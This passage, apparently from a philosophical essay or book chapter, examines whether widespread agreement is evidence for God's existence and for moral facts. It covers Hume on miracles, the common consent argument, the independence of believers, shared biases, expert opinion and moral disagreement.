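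Hume's first readers were mostly British Protestants, who already believed that Catholic miracles were false. He reminded them of the cures reported at the tomb of the Abbé Pâris in Paris. 120 witnesses had sworn to one of these cures. If so many sworn witnesses could be wrong, Protestants had to explain why the witnesses in the Bible deserved more trust.

His critics tried to do so. Some argued that other miracle stories served the interests of those who told them or came from religious frenzy. In 1751, Thomas Rutherforth advised Protestants to refute the best-attested Catholic miracles one at a time. An investigator should treat conflicting witnesses this way, provided the tests are the same for everyone. It is harder to justify rejecting a miracle because the doctrine it supports is false. Pascal had pointed out in the previous century that miracles are useless as evidence for a doctrine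 if we need the doctrine to decide which miracles to accept.

People who agree that a miracle happened may still disagree about what it means. When the Jansenists, a Catholic movement that the Jesuits opposed, reported a cure by a holy thorn, the Jesuit François Annat argued that God had performed the cure to show the Jansenists their errors.

Hume thought that testimony could establish an extraordinary event. If authors in every language agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers brought back the same story from everywhere, he would have believed it. But he refused to extend this to miracles that support a religion. Other philosophers have thought that believers around the world agree on something important, and that their agreement is evidence for it.

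### The common consent argument

According to the common consent argument, the fact that so many people believe in God is evidence that God exists. Versions of it go back to Plato and Cicero, but philosophers largely lost interest in it during the nineteenth century. Matheson, in *The Common Consent Argument*, sets it out in these steps:

1. Belief in God is very common.
2. God's existence would be a good explanation of why it is so common.
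3. It is a better explanation than any available rival.
4. Therefore, God exists.

The conclusion does not follow with certainty, but we often reason like this. In an example that Matheson takes from Kelly, someone wakes and sees that most of the neighbours have put out their recycling. The best explanation is that the collection is today, although the neighbours may all have the wrong day, or a prankster may have sent them false notices.

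Kelly defends a weaker conclusion, that widespread belief is significant evidence for God. An atheist could accept this and still think the suffering in the world is stronger evidence against God.

*Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism* (Braddock, 2023) offers two versions of that argument. The first holds that widespread belief in a claim is evidence for it unless something undermines that evidence, and argues that nothing does so for belief in God. The second argues that widespread belief in God favours God's existence because it would be more surprising under naturalism, which Braddock defines as the view that there are no supernatural agents, than if God existed. In the terms used for witnesses, Braddock is claiming that the agreement has a likelihood ratio above 1, but the argument does not show how far above 1 it is.

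### How much the believers agree on

Braddock's core claim is that there is a High God, a supreme being who created all of reality or ultimately governs it, but who need not be perfectly good or the only god. Braddock chooses this claim partly because more people accept it than believe in the all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God of traditional theology. Hunt (2022), in *Common Consent Arguments for Belief in God*, gives figures for several other core claims.

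| Core claim | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|
| Christianity is true | About 31% |
| The God of Abraham exists | About 57% |
| There is a God, with few further details | About 80% |
| There is a High God (Braddock's estimate) | About 90% |
| There is some ultimate religious reality | 87–93% |

Braddock's estimate may be too high. Christians and Muslims make up about 55 per cent of the world's population, Hindus 15 per cent and followers of folk religions 6 per cent. Even if all of them believed in a High God, the total would be only 76 per cent. More than half of everyone else, mainly Buddhists and people with no religious affiliation, would also have to believe in one to reach Braddock's 90 per cent. Braddock replies that many unaffiliated people believe in God, and that China, where most of them live, penalises religious affiliation, so some may hide their beliefs. But one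 of Braddock's main sources is the sociologist Phil Zuckerman, who, according to Matheson, seems to have counted people as believers even if the God they believed in was impersonal or one of several.

Suppose that the agreement raises the probability of a High God from 50 to 80 per cent. If a particular creed accounts for a tenth of that probability, it rises only from 5 to 8 per cent. The agreement may be good evidence against naturalism, but it gives little help in choosing a religion.

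Believers who treat widespread belief as evidence for a claim also have to treat widespread disbelief as evidence against it. A Christian who appeals to the 90 per cent who accept a High God, for example, should admit that about 69 per cent of people are not Christians. Kelly notes that many atheists and agnostics argue in this way from the divisions among believers.

Kelly also discusses whether believers share a belief. If "God" works like an ordinary name, a Christian and a Muslim can mean the same being while disagreeing about almost everything else, just as two people can disagree about the same neighbour. But the philosopher Mark Johnston argues that "God" is more like a title, which a being holds only if it meets certain conditions. On that view, people with very different ideas of God may not be talking about the same being. Similarly, two witnesses who both speak of "the robber"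 don't support each other's reports if they saw different men. Kelly is inclined to think that most people believe in God, but admits that a full answer would require settling difficult questions about language.

### Whether believers are independent

Kelly thinks the best objection to the argument is that most believers learned their religion from other people. Simply counting believers would imply that the case for Islam would be stronger if Muslim countries had had twice as many births in recent decades, which nobody thinks.

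Matheson cites Condorcet's theorem, under which 10,000 people who are each right 51 per cent of the time will produce a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time, and notes that there are billions of religious believers. But the theorem requires their judgments to be independent, as Matheson acknowledges. If the errors of any two believers had a correlation of only 0.1, then by the formula for averages, billions of believers would provide no more evidence than ten independent ones. The formula is only a rough guide to yes-or-no beliefs, but it shows why the number of separate traditions matters more than the number of people. Most of the agreement on a single God comes from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, which have a common origin.

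Defenders of the argument reply that some isolated peoples also believed in gods. This is better evidence than a large number of believers, but anthropologists have disagreed about whether these peoples believed in God or whether the visitors who described them read their own ideas into what they found.

Kelly's second reply is that people keep their religion long after childhood, when they could have given it up. We also learn from others that 2 + 2 = 4, and our agreement about it still has value as evidence. But keeping a belief is evidence for it only if people would have been more likely to abandon it had it been false. Arithmetic meets this condition, since a child taught that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon discover the mistake by counting coins. Suppose that 90 per cent of believers would keep their faith if God existed and 85 per cent would keep it if God did not. One believer's persistence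 would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 in favour of God's existence.

Braddock relies on Lackey's distinction between copying an answer blindly and adopting it after some thought, and argues that most adult believers have given their belief some thought. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans that Braddock cites, the most common reasons for believing in God were the design or beauty of the world (28.6 per cent) and the experience of God in everyday life (20.6 per cent). Only 7.2 per cent said they believed because of their upbringing. By Braddock's count, around 70 per cent gave reasons based on explanation, experience or testimony.

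However, that total includes the 9.8 per cent who said they believed because of the Bible, a common source. People may also be wrong about where their beliefs came from, as witnesses often are about details they have picked up from each other. The survey shows that many believers have reasons for their belief, but not that they would have reached it if they had grown up among people who rejected it.

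### A bias that everyone might share

Witnesses who have never met can still make the same false claim if they share a bias. Many psychologists of religion think that people naturally tend to see minds at work in the world. On one theory, mistaking a stick for a snake was safer for our ancestors than overlooking a real snake, so evolution left us too ready to detect living agents. We may therefore interpret a noise at night as a spirit, or a lucky coincidence as the work of a god.

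Nobody has shown that this tendency explains most religious belief. Kelly finds earlier explanations, such as Freud's theory that God is a substitute for a disappointing father, implausible. But a plausible rival explanation, even an unproven one, can weaken the evidence for God, just as a possible fault in a police line-up weakens an identification.

Braddock says that anyone making this objection must show that the bias is wholly responsible for the belief and that the bias is unreliable. The first demand is too strict, because a bias that caused only part of the agreement would still reduce the weight of that agreement. The second is more reasonable. If God guided evolution so that people would come to believe, the bias leads them to the truth. Anyone who calls it unreliable because it evolved without guidance is therefore assuming much of what is in dispute.

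A believer who gives this reply should not assume that evolution was guided, either. The other beliefs that the tendency produces are also evidence. Jason Marsh, whom Matheson quotes, argues that we should expect a tendency to detect agents to lead people to many kinds of spirits and gods, not specifically to one God. If God wanted people to know the truth, giving them this tendency seems an inefficient way to do it.

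Braddock's replies are also in tension with each other. To show that believers do not all rely on a common source, Braddock argues that human minds naturally incline towards a High God. But the stronger this inclination is, the less we learn from each additional person who has it. Kelly points out that if everyone were born believing in God, their agreement would be weaker evidence than if everyone came to believe through experience.

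Braddock's second argument depends on culture. If no God guided religious history, it could easily have gone in other directions, so it would be surprising that so many people ended up believing in a High God. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan offers a naturalistic explanation: belief in powerful gods who watch people's behaviour helped large societies cooperate, and so spread as those societies grew. Braddock replies that belief in karma could have served the same purpose.

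That may be true, but the agreement is less surprising if it depends on only a few events. More than half of the world's people are Christian or Muslim, so the success of two related religions explains most of it. Getting 90 heads from 100 coin tosses would be astonishing, but much less so if most of the coins were glued together.

Someone could also object that if God existed and wanted people to believe, nearly everyone would. Matheson replies that if you hire a gardener to clear your weeds and come home to find only 60 per cent of them gone, the best explanation is still that the gardener came, because weeds rarely disappear on their own. Similarly, if the present level of belief had a 20 per cent probability given God and a 5 per cent probability otherwise, it would favour God's existence by 4 to 1, even though we would have expected more belief if God existed. But nobody knows the real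 probabilities, and Hunt suspects that people decide what God would do after seeing what the world is like.

### Who the experts are

If 90 per cent of people believed that God had created each species separately, most biologists would not change their minds, and Braddock agrees that they should not. The biologists know more about the question. Some atheists make the same argument about belief in God, since highly educated people are less likely to believe.

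Braddock replies that it is unclear who the experts are. Most philosophers are atheists, but in surveys Braddock cites, more than 70 per cent of philosophers of religion, who specialise in the arguments about God, believe in God. In a 2009 survey of members of a large American scientific society, more than half said they believed in God or a higher power.

Neither figure settles the matter. People who already believe in God may be more likely to become philosophers of religion, and atheists may avoid a subject they consider closed. Knowing how many specialists changed their minds while studying the arguments, and in which direction, would be more informative. As for the scientists, "a higher power" is vaguer than a High God. They were also much less likely to believe than the American public, over 90 per cent of whom said in a 2018 survey that they believed in God or some other higher power.

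Kelly replies instead that a large group can outweigh a few people who know more. Suppose you see ten marbles drawn from an urn, seven of them black, and I see six other draws, one of them black. You have better evidence than I do, but together we have seen eight black marbles in sixteen draws, so you should lower your estimate of the share of black marbles from 70 to 50 per cent. On the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, the friends contestants chose to phone were right about 65 per cent of the time, while the studio audience's most popular answer was right 91 per cent.

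The audience members voted separately, however, and Kelly acknowledges that believers are not independent in this way. Experts are not fully independent either, because they read the same books and study with the same teachers. Counting experts instead of believers therefore cannot settle the dispute about expertise. Someone with a good argument for or against God's existence would do better to present it.

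### Whether disagreement counts against moral facts

People disagree about abortion, eating animals and how much the rich owe the poor. Some philosophers conclude from such disagreement that there are no moral facts. They reject moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.

Disagreement alone does not support this conclusion. Survivors of the Titanic disagreed about whether the ship had broken apart, although it had. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made a better argument in 1977 by comparing explanations of moral disagreement. Moral codes vary greatly between societies, and Mackie thought they reflect people's ways of life. People seem to approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than the other way round. If this explains their opinions, we do not need to suppose that anyone has perceived a moral fact.

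Moral realists can explain much of the disagreement too. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because only one of them thinks it prevents murders. Rich people have a motive to reject the idea that they should give most of their money away. Some moral questions are also difficult. If we would expect a lot of disagreement whether or not there were moral facts, the disagreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

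David Enoch surveyed the arguments in a 2009 paper, *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, and concluded that disagreement itself has almost no weight against moral realism. Some of the arguments fail, others present a challenge that realists may well be able to meet, and others assume what they are trying to prove. An argument of the last kind claims that people would still disagree about morality even if they knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly. A realist will answer that at least one of those people must be missing a moral fact. Enoch thinks some arguments do raise serious problems, but these problems are not really about disagreement. Explaining how we could discover moral facts that we cannot see or measure, for example, would be just as hard if everyone agreed.

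People can accept Enoch's conclusion about whether moral facts exist and still be much too confident that they know what those facts are. If conciliationism is right, disagreeing with an epistemic peer about abortion should make them less confident, though people on opposite sides often do not consider each other peers.

### Agreement on basic moral judgements

Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong and that kindness is good. Braddock, Hunt and Matheson all give moral examples like these when arguing that widespread beliefs are usually true. If such agreement counts as corroboration, it could support a core of shared moral beliefs even though people disagree about others.

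Some of these judgements are too vague to be very informative. "Murder" usually means wrongful killing, so nearly everyone who uses the word agrees that murder is wrong, though they may still disagree about war, euthanasia and the death penalty. "It is wrong to torture a child for fun" is more informative, and people who agree on it share a real moral belief.

Moral agreement could also come from a shared bias. Groups whose members killed each other freely would not have lasted long, so evolution and culture would have led people to condemn such killing whether or not there were moral facts. A moral realist can reply that people may also have condemned it because they saw what it did to the victims. Both explanations could be partly true, and we cannot tell them apart from the agreement alone.

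Agreement is stronger evidence when it goes against people's interests. Braddock acknowledges that strong majorities once accepted slavery. Slave owners profited from that view, and their societies gave little weight to what enslaved people thought. Such a majority is like witnesses who all work for the defendant. But when people who would benefit from a practice condemn it along with its victims, self-interest cannot explain why they agree.

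There may also be something wrong with adopting moral beliefs merely because other people hold them. Matheson suggests that someone who does this may have a true belief but not understand why it is true. This is a reason to examine the arguments for oneself, but other people's judgements are still evidence. For example, someone who finds nothing wrong with an act that almost everybody else considers cruel has good reason to reconsider.

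### Without a film or a wreck

A believer thinks the world's religions are like the German survivors in the search for HMAS Sydney, who gave different and partly mistaken accounts of something real. A sceptic thinks they are like the people on the coast, who may not have seen the battle. How much the religions agree does not settle the dispute, because the believer and the sceptic disagree about whether there was anything to witness.

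A record of people's past accuracy would help us judge their reliability on religious and moral questions, but nobody has one. Researchers could test McFadden and Wightman with rifle shots from known locations, but there is no comparable test for judging whether God exists or whether abortion is wrong. Matheson points out that believers' reliability on God's existence depends on whether God exists, so we cannot measure it without first answering that question. Matheson considers using their other religious beliefs as a guide, but these conflict so much that many of them must be false, which suggests that people are not very good at forming religious beliefs in general.

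Disagreement about details casts more doubt on a core religious claim than on the claim that a robbery happened, because believers often rely on the same scripture, teachers and experiences for the details as for the core claim. If these sources mislead people about the details, they may well mislead them about the core claim too. A believer can still reply that the core claim is easier to get right, just as it is easier to notice a robbery than to remember what coat the robber wore.

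Physical evidence is unlikely to settle religious and moral disputes, but people can check parts of them. Doctors can examine someone who claims a miraculous cure, and historians can compare a scripture with other records. In moral disputes, social scientists can study whether the death penalty prevents murders, and anyone can ask whether people apply their principles consistently. These checks can expose a false report or a bad argument, but they cannot show directly that there is a God or that a moral principle is true.

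People's prior odds make more difference in religious disagreements than in most criminal cases. Suppose a believer and a sceptic agree that worldwide belief in a High God has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the believer was 60 per cent confident that God exists, the evidence raises that to 86 per cent. If the sceptic was 5 per cent confident, it raises that to 17 per cent. They give the evidence the same weight but still disagree about whether God exists.
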